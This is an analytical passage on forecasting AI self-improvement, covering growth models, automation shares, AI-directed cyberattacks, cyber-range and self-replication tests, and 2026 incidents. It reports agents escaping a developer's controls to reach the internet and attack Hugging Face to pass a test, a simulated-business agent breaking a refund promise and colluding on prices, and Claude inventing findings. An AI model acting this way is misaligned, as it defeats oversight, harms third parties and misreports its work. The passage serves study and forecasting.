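Now suppose that AI does all the research and the number of chips stays the same. Software that is twice as efficient lets those chips run twice as many AI researchers, so E rises in proportion to A. Putting A in place of E gives

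growth rate of A = k × A^(λ−β)

Forecasters usually compare λ and β using the ratio r = λ/β, which they call the returns to research effort. With λ = 1, r is the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. As the software improves, its growth rate rises if r is above 1, stays constant (exponential growth) if r is exactly 1, and falls if r is below 1.

If r = 1.2 and λ = 1, then β is 0.83 and the growth rate is proportional to A^0.17. Each doubling of A multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.17, or about 1.12, so the next doubling takes about 0.89 times as long. If the first doubling takes a year, the later ones take 0.89 years, 0.79 years and so on. The times for infinitely many doublings add up to 1/(1 − 0.89), or about nine years.

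At r = 0.7, β is 1.43 and the exponent λ − β is −0.43, so each doubling takes 2^0.43, or about 1.35, times as long as the one before it. Progress slows even though AI still does all the research. This is why Cunningham and colleagues reject Good's claim that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow once machines could design better machines.

The result for r = 1.2 can't hold literally. After 30 doublings, software would be a billion times as efficient as it was initially, and the next doubling would take 11 days if the first had taken a year. Training and testing a new model would have to fit into those 11 days, and soon afterwards into minutes. The number of operations needed for a task also can't shrink forever. Genewein and colleagues point out that in finite systems, frictions usually slow growth long before any such singularity, which turns the curve into an S-shape.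 They add that nobody knows where this would happen for automated AI research. The equation may describe the early part of an acceleration well without showing how far it will go.

### Estimates of r

The most direct way to estimate r is to divide the past growth rate of software efficiency by the past growth rate of research effort. Cunningham and colleagues take both efficiency and effort to have tripled each year, which gives r = ln 3/ln 3 = 1, the boundary between acceleration and slowdown.

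The other estimates of software progress that they list would change r substantially. If effort tripled each year, r would be 0.83 for progress of 2.5 times a year, 1.1 for 3.5 times, and 2.1 for ten times. The estimates differ partly because the slower ones cover only pretraining, the first and largest stage of training a language model, while the two faster ones cover the whole process. Growth in research effort is also uncertain, because the headcounts that companies publish include staff who aren't researchers.

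Davidson and Houlden's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* (2025) gives the estimate that other writers repeat most, a central value of 1.2 with a range of 0.4 to 3.6. The table applies the basic model to that range, with λ = 1 and a one-year first doubling. Ten doublings are slightly more than the progress made between 2019 and 2026, when the time needed to train a model to GPT-2's level fell 700-fold.

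| r | Length of each doubling compared with the one before | Time for ten doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 2.8 times | about 18,000 years |
| 0.7 | 1.35 times | 54 years |
| 1.0 | the same | 10 years |
| 1.2 | 0.89 times | 6.3 years |
| 3.6 | 0.61 times | 2.5 years |

A range of 2.5 to 18,000 years is too wide to be much help in predicting a date. The central value of r, 1.2, also doesn't settle whether progress would accelerate. It is the midpoint of r's range on a logarithmic scale, and if every value on that scale were equally likely, r would have a 58% chance of being above 1.

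The extreme low-end results come from holding the number of chips fixed. But better AI earns money, which pays for more chips and data. Cunningham and colleagues add this economic loop to a later version of their model, and think it already operates within individual companies. The world's stock of AI chips has been growing about 3.3-fold a year, so an r of 0.7 means that software alone couldn't sustain the pace of progress, which would depend on building data centres. Construction faces its own obstacles, such as local opposition, which ended at least 20 data-centre projects in the United States in the first three months of 2026.

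Davidson and Houlden ran many simulations with different values of r and other uncertain quantities, including how far software can improve before it reaches its limits. They estimated those limits largely from interviews in which people guessed how much efficiency was still to be gained. Critics said the limits are far more uncertain than the simulations allowed, and one of the two later called this criticism "totally fair". A wider range would put more probability on very large intelligence explosions.

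In an earlier study, *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Eth and Davidson examined whether r is above 1 and concluded that the feedback from automated research could plausibly overcome diminishing returns. Cunningham and colleagues also cite the study for the finding that software progress has not historically been able to accelerate with a constant number of human researchers. The two findings are consistent because acceleration without AI researchers would require ideas to get easier to find as software improves (β below zero), while acceleration with them only requires β to be smaller than λ.

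### When AI does part of the research

The basic model assumes full automation, which no company has reached. AI that makes 55% of the work 12 times faster doubles the overall pace, according to the formula applied to Anthropic's staff polls. With the same 12-fold speedup, AI would have to cover 87% of the work to make the overall pace five times faster, and 98% to make it ten times faster.

As AI gets faster, the share of work still done by people soon matters more than the AI's speed. If 90% of the work is automated, AI that is 12 times as fast as people speeds up the whole process 5.7 times, and even infinitely fast AI could not speed it up more than ten times. Halving the people's share to 5% raises that maximum to 20 times.

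*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) presents a growth model in which better technology has two effects. It raises the amount of research that a given amount of computing can do, and it shrinks the share of tasks that only people can do. The tasks complement each other, so a surplus of one is a poor replacement for a shortage of another. For example, if an AI can write code but can't judge which experiments are worthwhile, running more copies of it helps less and less. In the model, progress keeps accelerating because tasks steadily move from people to AI.

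Partial automation can also produce what Cunningham and colleagues call a growth spurt, an acceleration that stops by itself. Suppose training a model consists of two processes that cost the same, and AI can improve only one of them. Making that process free would only halve the total cost. Some components also have natural limits. If the low-level code that runs on the chips already uses 50% of their capacity, research can at most double its efficiency.

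*An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares an agent to a robot that helps pick apples but reaches only the low branches. A company that buys the robot gets a sudden large harvest, then very little more until a taller robot arrives. METR's results on the NanoGPT speedrun, where agents lost their advantage over people at budgets of around $3,000, are consistent with this model. Forecasting is difficult because a temporary spurt looks the same at first as the start of a lasting acceleration.

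AI progress may also speed up in only some abilities. The loop only needs AI that is good at improving algorithms. Cunningham and colleagues think this narrow acceleration is more likely in the near term, concentrated in work that computers can check, such as software and mathematics. A narrow system might discover methods that make AI better at everything, such as a way to learn from far fewer examples. But a mathematical model could also correctly predict rapid progress on benchmarks while AI's judgement about research goals improved slowly.

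### Whether thinking can replace experiments

Even AI that could do every task a researcher does would need computing power to test its ideas, which would limit the speed of research. This limit is called the compute bottleneck. How much it matters depends on how far careful thinking can reduce the need for experiments, for example by picking better ones or learning more from small ones.

Economists use the elasticity of substitution, σ, to measure how easily thinking can replace computing in research. Suppose that thinking and computing contribute equally at the start, and that AI then supplies 100 times as much thinking with no extra computing. With σ = 2.58, research output rises 35-fold. With σ = 1 it rises tenfold, and with σ = 0.5 it rises less than twofold. With σ = 0 it doesn't rise at all, because each idea needs a fixed amount of computing.

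Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, worked out what this means for acceleration on a fixed stock of chips. If σ is above 1, an explosion requires the familiar condition that r is above 1. If σ is exactly 1, r has to be higher, and it has to exceed 2 if computing and thinking are equally important. If σ is below 1, an explosion is possible only if ideas get easier to find as software improves. In that case human researchers could cause an explosion without any AI, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible.

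They then estimated σ from the behaviour of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, when computing became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages. If companies responded by using far more computing per employee, this would suggest that computing and researchers can substitute for each other. The estimate was 2.58, well into the range where an explosion is possible.

Whitfill and Wu repeated the calculation, this time measuring computing by the number of near-frontier experiments it could run, because useful experiments may have to grow along with frontier models. The estimate fell to −0.10. The model doesn't allow negative values, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and zero would mean that thinking can't replace experiments at all. The result changed because a unit of computing became cheaper, while an experiment the size of a frontier model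 became more expensive, even compared with wages. Companies that spent more on computing were therefore buying more of something cheap by the first measure, but by the second they were paying for expensive experiments they couldn't do without.

Neither estimate is clearly better. Whitfill and Wu have more reliable data for the first, but if it were correct, accounting for the size of frontier models shouldn't have changed the answer. Both estimates use the same number of observations, 27, each covering one company in one year. Both also assume, based on a single report about OpenAI in 2024, that research used a third as much computing as training in every company and year. Epoch AI later estimated that OpenAI put about 90% of its research and development computing that year into experiments and 10% into final training runs. σ would be unaffected if the assumed ratio were wrong by the same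 factor throughout, but if the true ratio changed over time, the second estimate in particular could be badly wrong.

Training can also be a bottleneck. Cunningham and colleagues cite work by Gundlach and colleagues showing that many algorithmic improvements help mainly at large scale. In the most extreme version, better algorithms add nothing once they exceed what the available computing power for training can exploit, so capability stops rising when computing power stops growing, no matter how much research AI does.

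METR saw no significant bottleneck at Anthropic for the coming year, but this doesn't show which of the two estimates of σ is right, because Anthropic's computing power is still growing and σ matters most when thinking grows much faster than computing. The clearest test would be to randomly vary research teams' staff and computing power and compare what they achieve. As a cheaper substitute, Cunningham and colleagues suggest asking managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both.

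### How strong the loop is now

Cunningham and colleagues avoid needing a full theory of research by multiplying three quantities: the increase in research effort from a one-point rise on Epoch's capabilities index, the increase in the index from better algorithms, and r. If the product is above 1, AI progress can accelerate without more people or chips, which they call a self-sustaining acceleration.

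They set r at 1. They set the link from algorithms to the index at 6.5, so doubling software efficiency adds about 4.5 points to the index. The product then exceeds 1 if each index point increases research effort by more than 1/6.5, or about 15%.

They compared this with actual progress over the 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, and Claude Opus 4.8. They assumed that AI gave no uplift at the start and used a survey for the end, in which Anthropic's engineers reported a fourfold uplift. The 16th root of four is 1.09, so each point raised the uplift by about 9%. They think the fourfold figure is very likely too high and conclude that the loop isn't yet strong enough, although it seems to be getting stronger.

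The conclusion depends heavily on r. With a 9% gain per point, the product is about 0.56, so an r above 1.8 would push it past 1, and 1.8 is well inside Davidson and Houlden's range. In METR's *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), a note on the paper, two of its authors describe the calibration as "very loose" and say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

Naam is more sceptical, estimating in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026) that the loop would have to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself. In the formula of Cunningham and colleagues, that corresponds to a product between 0.1 and 0.2, which would mean AI had raised total research effort by only about 30 to 60% since early 2025. With the fourfold uplift that Anthropic's engineers reported, the loop would have to become only 1.8 times stronger. Most of the disagreement is therefore about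 how much research AI adds.

Naam supports his low estimate with evidence from ordinary work at AI companies. OpenAI's models completed only 86% of research tasks without human help, even when the tasks would take a person less than 15 minutes. He distinguishes five types of self-improvement, the last of which is a runaway loop, and finds good evidence only for the first two, in which AI makes researchers more productive or improves smaller models. He expects AI to improve itself autonomously eventually, but doubts that this would lead to a runaway loop without a major conceptual breakthrough. He also grants that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI progress and that he could be doing the same.

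### What the November result changes

Both calculations came before METR's November study of Anthropic, whose central figures imply that AI had multiplied the company's pace by about 1.7. If pace rises in proportion to research effort, that increase over 16 index points works out to 3.4% per point. The product is then 0.22, and the loop would have to be 4.6 times stronger, which is close to the lower end of Naam's range.

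This is probably too low, because part of Anthropic's progress comes from using more computing power for training, which AI researchers don't speed up directly. If algorithms would have supplied half of the progress without AI, they must have improved about 2.4 times as fast to produce the same overall result, which gives 5.6% a point and a product of about 0.36. On either assumption, a doubled pace is compatible with a loop that can't yet sustain itself.

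The staff polls lead to a different answer, because their average of 12 times, spread over 16 points, is 17% a point, just over the threshold. Anthropic's newest internal model is probably more than 16 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which would lower the figure, and METR regards the polls as very weak evidence. Still, the conclusion about whether the loop has crossed the threshold depends on using either the staff's reports or METR's estimate of the company's pace.

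These figures are all averages since early 2025, and the loop could be stronger today. METR thinks AI's share of the speed-up has grown since late 2025. But for the loop's strength to have reached 15% per index point by now, the whole factor of 1.7 would have to have come from the last four index points.

The November result also weakens the case for setting r at 1, because that estimate assumes steady growth and Anthropic's has not been steady. If r and λ were both 1, doubling the pace of algorithmic progress within a year would take about a tenfold rise in research effort, compared with the threefold rise that Cunningham and colleagues assumed. If effort rose less than tenfold, r must be above 1. A tenfold rise is conceivable, since OpenAI reported in July that the share of its research computing used by internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. Outsiders would need to know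 what Anthropic spends on agents to tell whether its effort rose tenfold or r is above 1.

### Fast progress and self-amplifying progress

*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) treats the same question as a physicist would, as one about whether a system is stable. It defines a reproduction number for AI research, similar to the one for epidemics. This number is the boost that a small improvement gives to later research, divided by the rate at which further research gets harder. Small improvements grow from one generation of models to the next if the number is above 1 and fade if it is below 1. In the basic model with full automation, the number equals r.

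Burtsev shows that the number can stay the same while progress speeds up. In his simplest model, more money, people or chips strengthen the boost and make the harder problems arrive sooner, in equal measure. Fast progress therefore doesn't prove self-amplification, which may also begin too slowly for anyone to notice. A doubled pace at Anthropic doesn't show which side of the threshold the company is on. That would require measuring the boost and the increasing difficulty separately over several generations of models.

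The boost also depends on how much of AI's work survives testing and ends up in the next model. Suppose the full boost is 3 and the difficulty rate is 2. The reproduction number is then 0.75 if half of the boost gets through, and 1.2 if 80% does. A company could thus cross the threshold by reviewing and integrating AI's work more quickly, without a more capable model. Because self-amplification can start at different levels of capability, a forecast of when AI will reach a particular level isn't a forecast of when self-amplification will start.

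Even above the threshold, the time needed to develop each new model limits how fast AI can improve itself. With a reproduction number of 1.5 and a new generation every six months, an initial advantage can grow by at most a factor of 1.5 in six months, or 2.25 in a year, no matter how many AI researchers there are.

The acceleration can also end before it reaches very advanced AI. Burtsev's reference scenario uses a scale from 0, today's AI, to 1, the limit of current methods, with human-level AI at 0.5 and superintelligence at 0.8. Research difficulty is 2 for today's AI, 4 at human level and 10 at superintelligence. Dividing a constant boost of 3 by these difficulties gives reproduction numbers of 1.5, 0.75 and 0.3, so self-amplification would stop a third of the way along the scale, before human-level AI. Burtsev calls the positions on the scale illustrative and doesn't offer the scenarios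 as forecasts. A scientific breakthrough could also move the limit.

Improvements also spread between companies through publications, software and people who change jobs. If two laboratories each have a reproduction number of 0.7 on their own, and each gains a further 0.4 from the other's advances, together they reach 1.1 and can sustain an acceleration that neither could sustain alone. Estimates based only on Anthropic might therefore miss an acceleration across the whole field.

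### From a model to a date

To produce a date, a model needs a forecast of AI capability over time, a rule for how much research AI can do at each level of capability, and a growth equation for how the extra research speeds up progress. METR's Thomas Kwa built a simplified version of the *AI Futures Model* with only eight parameters. His version predicts that AI will do 99% of AI research and development in about 2032.

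An even simpler calculation shows what such a date depends on. Suppose that in October 2026 AI does 55% of AI research and only people can do the other 45%. Suppose also that the capabilities index keeps rising by 14 points a year, and that the share only people can do halves each time the index rises by a fixed amount.

| Index points needed to halve the human-only share | 90% automated | 99% automated |
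|---|---|---|
| 7 | late 2027 | mid-2029 |
| 14 | end of 2028 | spring 2032 |
| 28 | early 2031 | autumn 2037 |

The middle row agrees with Kwa's model only because 14 points was a convenient number to choose. No published measurement shows whether 7, 14 or 28 is closest to the truth, and the choice among them moves the date for 99% automation by eight years. The definition of "automated" also matters, since going from 90% to 99% takes more than three years in the middle row. The starting point matters less. If 80% of the work today required people, the dates in that row would be ten months later.

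The calculation leaves out feedback. If AI kept the index rising at twice the assumed rate, the dates in the middle row would become those in the top row. Halving the number of index points would have at least as large an effect, and there is hardly any evidence for what that number should be. In its note on the economics paper, METR similarly describes the step from better models to faster algorithmic progress as the most uncertain link in the loop.

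The returns to research effort, r, matter most after full automation. If software efficiency is tripling each year at that point, the first doubling takes 7.6 months. Ten doublings would then take four years at r = 1.2 and 34 years at r = 0.7. If automation also made research five times as fast from the first day, these times would fall to about ten months and seven years. Forecasting when superintelligence will arrive therefore requires an estimate of r, while the date of automated research depends mainly on how quickly AI is taking over the remaining tasks.

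## AI in cyberattacks directed by people

Cyberattacks are a documented case of AI taking over most of the tasks in a skilled job. Since 2025, some attackers have chosen the targets and the purpose but left most of the technical work to AI agents. These attacks can look like early signs of strategic AI because the agents work for hours against real organisations with little help. Whether they are evidence of strategy depends on which decisions the agents made and which the attackers made.

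### The espionage campaign of 2025

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic detected an espionage operation that used Claude Code, its coding agent. The company attributed the operation to a Chinese state-sponsored group it labelled GTG-1002. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes attacks on roughly 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. The group broke into a few of them.

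People chose the targets and built the software that divided each attack into small tasks, passed them to Claude and tracked the results. During an attack, they decided whether to move from looking for weaknesses to exploiting them, whether to use stolen passwords to go further into a network, and what data to take. Claude worked largely alone between these decisions. It also sorted the stolen data by its likely intelligence value.

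Anthropic estimates that AI did 80 to 90% of the tactical work. It inferred this from the number, speed and pattern of requests, which at their peak came several times a second. In one example, Claude spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a weakness, and the operator spent two to ten minutes reviewing its findings and approving the break-in. In another, Claude spent two to six hours on a database, and the operator spent five to 20 minutes. The operator therefore supplied at most a seventh of the working time in each example. But the operator used that time to approve the break-in and decide what to steal, so AI's share of the work is a poor measure of its share of the decisions.

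Anthropic trains Claude to refuse harmful requests, so the operators also hid the purpose of the work. They posed as employees of legitimate security firms, described the attacks as defensive testing, and gave Claude tasks that each looked harmless on their own. Claude did most of the technical work of an espionage campaign while being misled about its purpose. It could not have done so if the work had required it to set that purpose itself.

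Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes invented them. It reported passwords that didn't work and presented publicly available information as important discoveries. The operators had to check its claims, and Anthropic regards this as a remaining obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

Outside researchers doubted the high figure for autonomy. In Live Science's *Experts divided over claim that Chinese hackers launched world-first AI-powered cyber attack*, cybersecurity professor Katerina Mitrokotsa called the operation "a hybrid model" in which people supervised the critical decisions. She thought ordinary scripts could have achieved similar efficiencies. Seun Ajao, a data scientist, found many details plausible but probably overstated. Mike Wilkes, who teaches at Columbia University and New York University, dismissed the individual attacks as trivial but was alarmed that AI had largely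 coordinated them. Anthropic agreed with outside experts that effective attacks of this kind still need skilled people, according to CyberScoop's *China's 'autonomous' AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work*.

Nobody outside Anthropic can check the estimate, and it may be too high for the operation as a whole because Anthropic sees only what people do with Claude. Its data would miss most of the planning, and whatever other teams did with the access that the operators seem to have passed to them. The 80 to 90% figure is best read as AI's share of the technical steps in the part of the campaign that Anthropic could observe.

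### What attackers did in 2026

Most attackers use AI much less ambitiously. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) analysed 832 accounts that Anthropic banned between March 2025 and March 2026. Of these, 69% used Claude to develop attack tools, mostly malicious software. Only 54 accounts, or 6.5%, used it to move from one computer to another inside a victim's network. GTG-1002 stood out for the software that let Claude connect the stages of an attack, not for the variety of its techniques. It used 30 techniques, compared with a median of 16, but several accounts rated as low-risk used more than 30.

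The share of accounts rated at least medium-risk rose from 33% in the first half of the period to 56% in the second. Guru and colleagues concede that better detection may explain some of the rise. They also picked accounts they had enough detail about, so the percentages may not hold for attackers in general.

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. In most of them, AI carried out or coordinated parts of the attack, while people chose the targets and reviewed what the AI stole. According to Reuters' *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026), Anthropic also said that people often oversaw the operations instead of carrying them out themselves.

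One of these groups, GTG-20006, which Anthropic links to Russia, spied on more than 20 organisations, mainly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe, with a particular interest in military drones. Its AI agents checked whether security products had detected its hacking tools, and revised any detected tool until it escaped detection. The human operator intervened mostly to refine the agents' instructions.

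This is an improvement loop, but it has the same limits as AlphaEvolve and the other systems that improve programs. People chose the test, which was whether a security product raised an alarm, and the agents changed only the tools, not Claude itself. A tool that is harder to detect doesn't help the agents make the next revision, so the process isn't recursive.

Another group, GTG-10007, targeted about 50 organisations. Anthropic identified two of its Chinese-speaking operators as undergraduates. The group's AI agents looked for unknown flaws in security products and gathered intelligence even while the operators were away. One automated process used the results of each search to extend the list of targets for the next. This case comes closest of these to AI choosing whom to attack, but the operators chose the kinds of organisation the search started from and took a direct part in intrusions.

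A third group stole access keys for AI services and used those services to run its attacks, so its victims paid for the computing. An AI improving itself strategically would need to secure computing power, and stealing access keys is one way to do it. In this case, though, the thieves were people who wanted the computing for their own attacks. They also tried more than a dozen ways to reach an unreleased Claude model, and all of them failed.

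Anthropic chose these cases because they were notable, and warns that they aren't typical. It found no use of its strongest models, Fable and Mythos, in any of the cyberattacks. The attacks therefore don't show what the most capable AI of 2026 could do, so controlled tests are important.

### Tests on simulated networks

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tests frontier models on simulated computer networks called cyber ranges. Its range "The Last Ones" simulates a company network that takes 32 steps to take over fully. AISI estimates that people would need 20 hours to finish it, according to Help Net Security's *Testing reveals Claude Mythos's offensive capabilities and limits*. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that in April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish the range, succeeding in three of ten attempts.

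By May, a newer version of the same model had finished six of ten attempts, three more than the earlier version. That difference could easily be chance, since two equally good versions would differ by at least that much about a quarter of the time. The new version also completed a second range, "Cooling Tower", in three of ten attempts, which is stronger evidence of improvement because no model had completed it before. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished "The Last Ones" in three of ten attempts.

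Both ranges leave out much of what makes real attacks difficult. The Decoder's *Claude Mythos can autonomously compromise weakly defended enterprise networks end-to-end* notes that they have no active defenders or security monitoring. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* describes the networks as small, and the attacker already has a way in. A failed attempt uses up only computing power, so the agent can try again. On a monitored network, the first failure might alert someone who shuts the attacker out.

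AISI also measures a time horizon for cyberattack skills, using shorter, self-contained tasks and an 80% success rate. In November 2025 it estimated that the horizon doubled every eight months. By February 2026 it estimated that the horizon had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. Over two years, the horizon would grow eightfold at the first rate and about 34-fold at the second.

Leaving out any single model changes the February estimate only slightly, to between 4.1 and 5.0 months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then far exceeded the trend, and AISI doesn't know whether they are isolated jumps or the start of a faster trend. AISI is also running out of tasks hard enough to test new models. Only six take experts eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview solved all six every time.

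AISI limits each attempt to 2.5 million tokens, the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes. Without the limit, success rates are so high that AISI can't calculate a horizon. The published horizons therefore understate what an attacker who uses more tokens could do. On the ranges, AISI allows up to 100 million tokens, and results would probably still improve with more. The growth rate of the horizons is more useful for forecasting than their level, but AISI says its evidence doesn't establish when AI will reach any particular threshold.

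### OpenAI's cyber ratings

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has High and Critical levels for cyberattacks as well as for self-improvement. A model rated High removes a current limit on how many attacks people can carry out, by automating either whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets or the discovery and exploitation of useful vulnerabilities.

A model is Critical if it can, without human help, find previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems and write working attacks on them. It is also Critical if it can devise and carry out new strategies against well-defended targets when given only a general goal.

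A rating therefore describes what a model could do at a user's request, and even at the Critical level, the goal can come entirely from the user. Results on AISI's ranges can't determine the ratings, because the parts of the rating definitions that concern whole operations refer to defended targets, and the ranges have no defenders.

### From assistant to setting its own aims

No standard scale of autonomy exists for cyberattacks, so the scale below sorts these cases by which decisions people still make.

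| Role of the AI | What people still decide | Cases |
|---|---|---|
| Assistant | Everything. AI supplies code or advice, and people carry out the attack. | Most of the accounts that Guru and colleagues studied |
| Operator | The target and each general task, such as finding customer data. AI works out how to do it. | Criminals in Anthropic's 2026 report who often did not understand the networks they were robbing |
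| Coordinator | The targets, and approval at a few key points. AI runs the stages in between. | GTG-1002 |
| Unattended worker | The goal and the scope. AI runs without approval along the way. | The tool revision of GTG-20006, the flaw research of GTG-10007, Mythos Preview on AISI's ranges |
| Strategist | A general goal. AI chooses the approach and devises new methods. | The second route to OpenAI's Critical rating |
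| Independent actor | Nothing, except perhaps whether to stop it. AI sets the objective. | None of these cases |

Some operations belong in more than one row. For example, GTG-10007 let its research into flaws run unattended but took part in intrusions itself. Anthropic also doesn't describe every decision in every case.

Moving from assistant to unattended worker mainly requires reliability and good software around the model. An attacker who accepts more mistakes can make this move with an unchanged model by removing approval steps. Greater hacking skill doesn't bring about the last move, to an AI acting on a goal people didn't give it, because people would have to stop supplying the goal or the AI would have to replace it.

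### A forecast about misuse

Forecasts about AI and cyberattacks can be quite precise without covering strategic AI. In *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*, a report from the research organisation GovAI, Halstead and Righetti (2026) consider worms, malicious programs that spread from computer to computer by themselves. They think the main obstacle to a destructive worm is what they call an elite exploit, code that can take control of widely used software without the victim doing anything.

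Cybersecurity experts and superforecasters (people with unusually good forecasting records) estimated when frontier AI would enable a quarter of moderately skilled lone hackers to develop an elite exploit in three months of full-time work. The median expert forecast 2031 and the median superforecaster 2029. Respondents also judged that if this ability had been widely available, a worm causing at least $10 billion of damage in 2026 would have been roughly three times as likely.

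Only 17 to 21 people answered each round of the survey, between July 2025 and January 2026. Halstead and Righetti now consider both dates conservative, because Mythos Preview is far better at writing exploits than earlier models. They don't think the event has happened, since no version without strong safeguards is publicly available. So a company's release policy can delay the event even after a capable enough model exists.

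Unlike "5 to 15 years", this forecast is about an event that a study could confirm. But the event concerns what hackers can do with AI, and it could happen in 2029 with models that never do anything unasked. The date therefore can't be used to predict when strategic AI will arrive.

Worms also show that a program can act without supervision even if it has no aims and makes no plans. Halstead and Righetti discuss two from 2017, WannaCry and NotPetya, which spread without the help of AI. NotPetya's makers designed it to confine the damage to Ukraine, but it caused severe harm around the world.

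The survey leaves out worms that use AI to change their own code after release. Scientific American's *Scientists just built a powerful AI computer worm* reports that researchers have built, in an isolated virtual environment, a prototype worm that learns as it spreads. Such a worm could adapt its methods to each computer, but this would not mean that it had chosen to spread.

### What carries over to self-improvement

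An AI that can break into a well-defended network would not necessarily choose to do so, or be able to build a better AI. People set the goal in the attacks by GTG-1002 and the later groups, so we can't infer from these cases what the models would have pursued on their own, or whether they would have attacked at all. Attacks that agents begin without being asked are more relevant to that question.

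Skill at hacking also differs from skill at AI research. An attacker usually finds out quickly whether a step worked, such as whether a password opens a system, while a training method can take weeks to test. An AI that stole computing power would still have to choose which experiments to run on it. The agents in the shadow evaluations failed mainly because they settled on weak ideas too early, and breaking into more computers would not have corrected that.

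Agents used in cyberattacks have shown some of the abilities that automated research requires. They have completed long chains of actions, recovered from errors and kept working without supervision. Claude kept track of GTG-1002's operations over several days, so the operators didn't have to reconstruct what it had done. When a tool failed, GTG-20006's agents revised it and tested it again.

A simplified calculation shows why agents need to recover from errors. If the 32 steps of "The Last Ones" were equally hard and independent, a model would have to succeed at each step 96.3% of the time to complete all of them in 30% of attempts, and 98.4% of the time to complete them in 60%. At 98.4%, it would complete a chain ten times as long in less than 1% of attempts. Real steps aren't independent, and agents can often return to a failed one. But a long research project may involve thousands of steps,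 so an agent that can't correct its own mistakes will rarely finish, even if it usually succeeds at each step.

AISI calculates a doubling time of 4.2 months from METR's software tasks, close to its own 4.7 months for cyberattacks before the latest models. The similarity makes it less likely that METR's trend is peculiar to its tasks. It isn't independent confirmation, though, because both organisations test largely the same models on related skills, and both have too few long tasks.

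Forecasters who rely on the cyber evidence may also expect unsupervised AI research too early. When Claude invented a password for GTG-1002, the operators could discover the error by trying the password. An invented or misread result in AI research can go unnoticed much longer, and other experiments may build on it in the meantime. Agents would therefore have to be more reliable, or better at checking their own work, before a company could let them do research unsupervised for as long as GTG-10007 left its agents unsupervised.

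## Tests and incidents that bear on strategic autonomy

Cyberattacks that people direct are weak evidence of whether an AI would set its own aims and secure what it needs to reach them. Researchers have tested parts of this in simulations, and several incidents in 2026 show what agents did without being asked. In the largest, about 700 of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The agents organised themselves and kept going for days, but their aim was to get a passing score on a test.

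### Signs that people can observe

To look for strategy in an AI's behaviour, researchers need signs that ordinary tool use wouldn't explain equally well.

| Sign | What would count | What ordinary tool use explains |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing an aim | An agent pursues a goal that no user, developer or other agent gave it. | A detour on the way to an assigned goal |
| Long planning | An agent keeps to its own plan for months and revises it after setbacks. | Many steps in a task that someone else laid out |
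| Securing resources | An agent obtains money, computing power or access beyond what its task needs. | Using whatever the task requires |
| Persistence | An agent protects its access or continued operation after the task is over. | Working until the budget runs out |
| Accepting a loss now | An agent gives up a good result today for more influence later. | Abandoning a task that has already failed |
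| Improving itself | An agent uses its resources to change its own model or its successor. | Improving a tool for the current job |

An agent can show some of these signs without the others. Most tests also measure only whether an AI can do something when told to, but strategic self-improvement requires it to act without being told.

### Running a simulated business

Backlund and Petersson's *Vending-Bench* (2025) tests long-term planning by having an agent run a simulated vending machine, which involves ordering stock, setting prices and paying a daily fee. Each step is easy, but a full run uses more than 20 million tokens. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o3-mini made a profit in most runs, but every model had some runs that collapsed. Agents misread delivery schedules, forgot orders, or fell into loops of irrelevant messages from which they rarely recovered. These failures didn't coincide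 with the model's working memory filling up, so a larger memory alone would probably not have prevented them.

Results improved quickly in the second version of the test, which simulates a year of business starting with $500. Claude Opus 4.5 finished with about $5,000 on average in November 2025, and Opus 4.6 with about $8,000 in February 2026. Andon Labs, the company behind the test, reported that Opus 4.6 had promised a customer a refund and not paid it, and had agreed on prices with competitors in a version with several machines. Nobody suggested these tactics, but Andon Labs had instructed the agent to do whatever it took to maximise its bank balance.

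A simulated year also takes far less than a year to run, and the market's rules stay the same throughout. Running a vending machine never requires an agent to notice that its original goal no longer makes sense, as a research programme would.

### Money, computing power and copies

To keep running against its developer's wishes, an AI would need to get itself running on other computers. AISI's RepliBench (2025) divides this into four abilities: obtaining resources, copying the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), installing the copy on other computers, and keeping it running. Models did well on many of the separate tasks but had trouble passing identity checks and setting up copies that would last.

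AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) found that models' success rate on its self-replication tests rose from under 5% in 2023 to over 60% in 2025. The tests took place in controlled, simplified settings. In real conditions, a model would have to complete several of the tested steps in a row without anyone noticing, and AISI judged that models at the time could not.

As on AISI's simulated networks, having to complete every step can greatly lower the overall success rate. A model that succeeds at each of five independent steps 60% of the time completes all five in only 8% of attempts. At 95% a step, it completes them in 77%. If success rates follow an S-shaped curve, a rise from 5% to 60% in two years implies about 95% a year and a half later, in early 2027. That would be a forecast of what a model can do in a laboratory, not of when a model will try to copy itself or whether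 it would escape notice.

The events of 2026 are not reassuring about how quickly a developer would notice such behaviour. OpenAI says that agents in training had exploited a flaw to reach the internet by 26 May, and that an internal team saw some disallowed internet access around that time. Agents got around the company's controls again from 8 July. Eleven days later, on 19 July, OpenAI detected the suspicious activity that led it to connect them with the attack on Hugging Face.

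### The attack on Hugging Face

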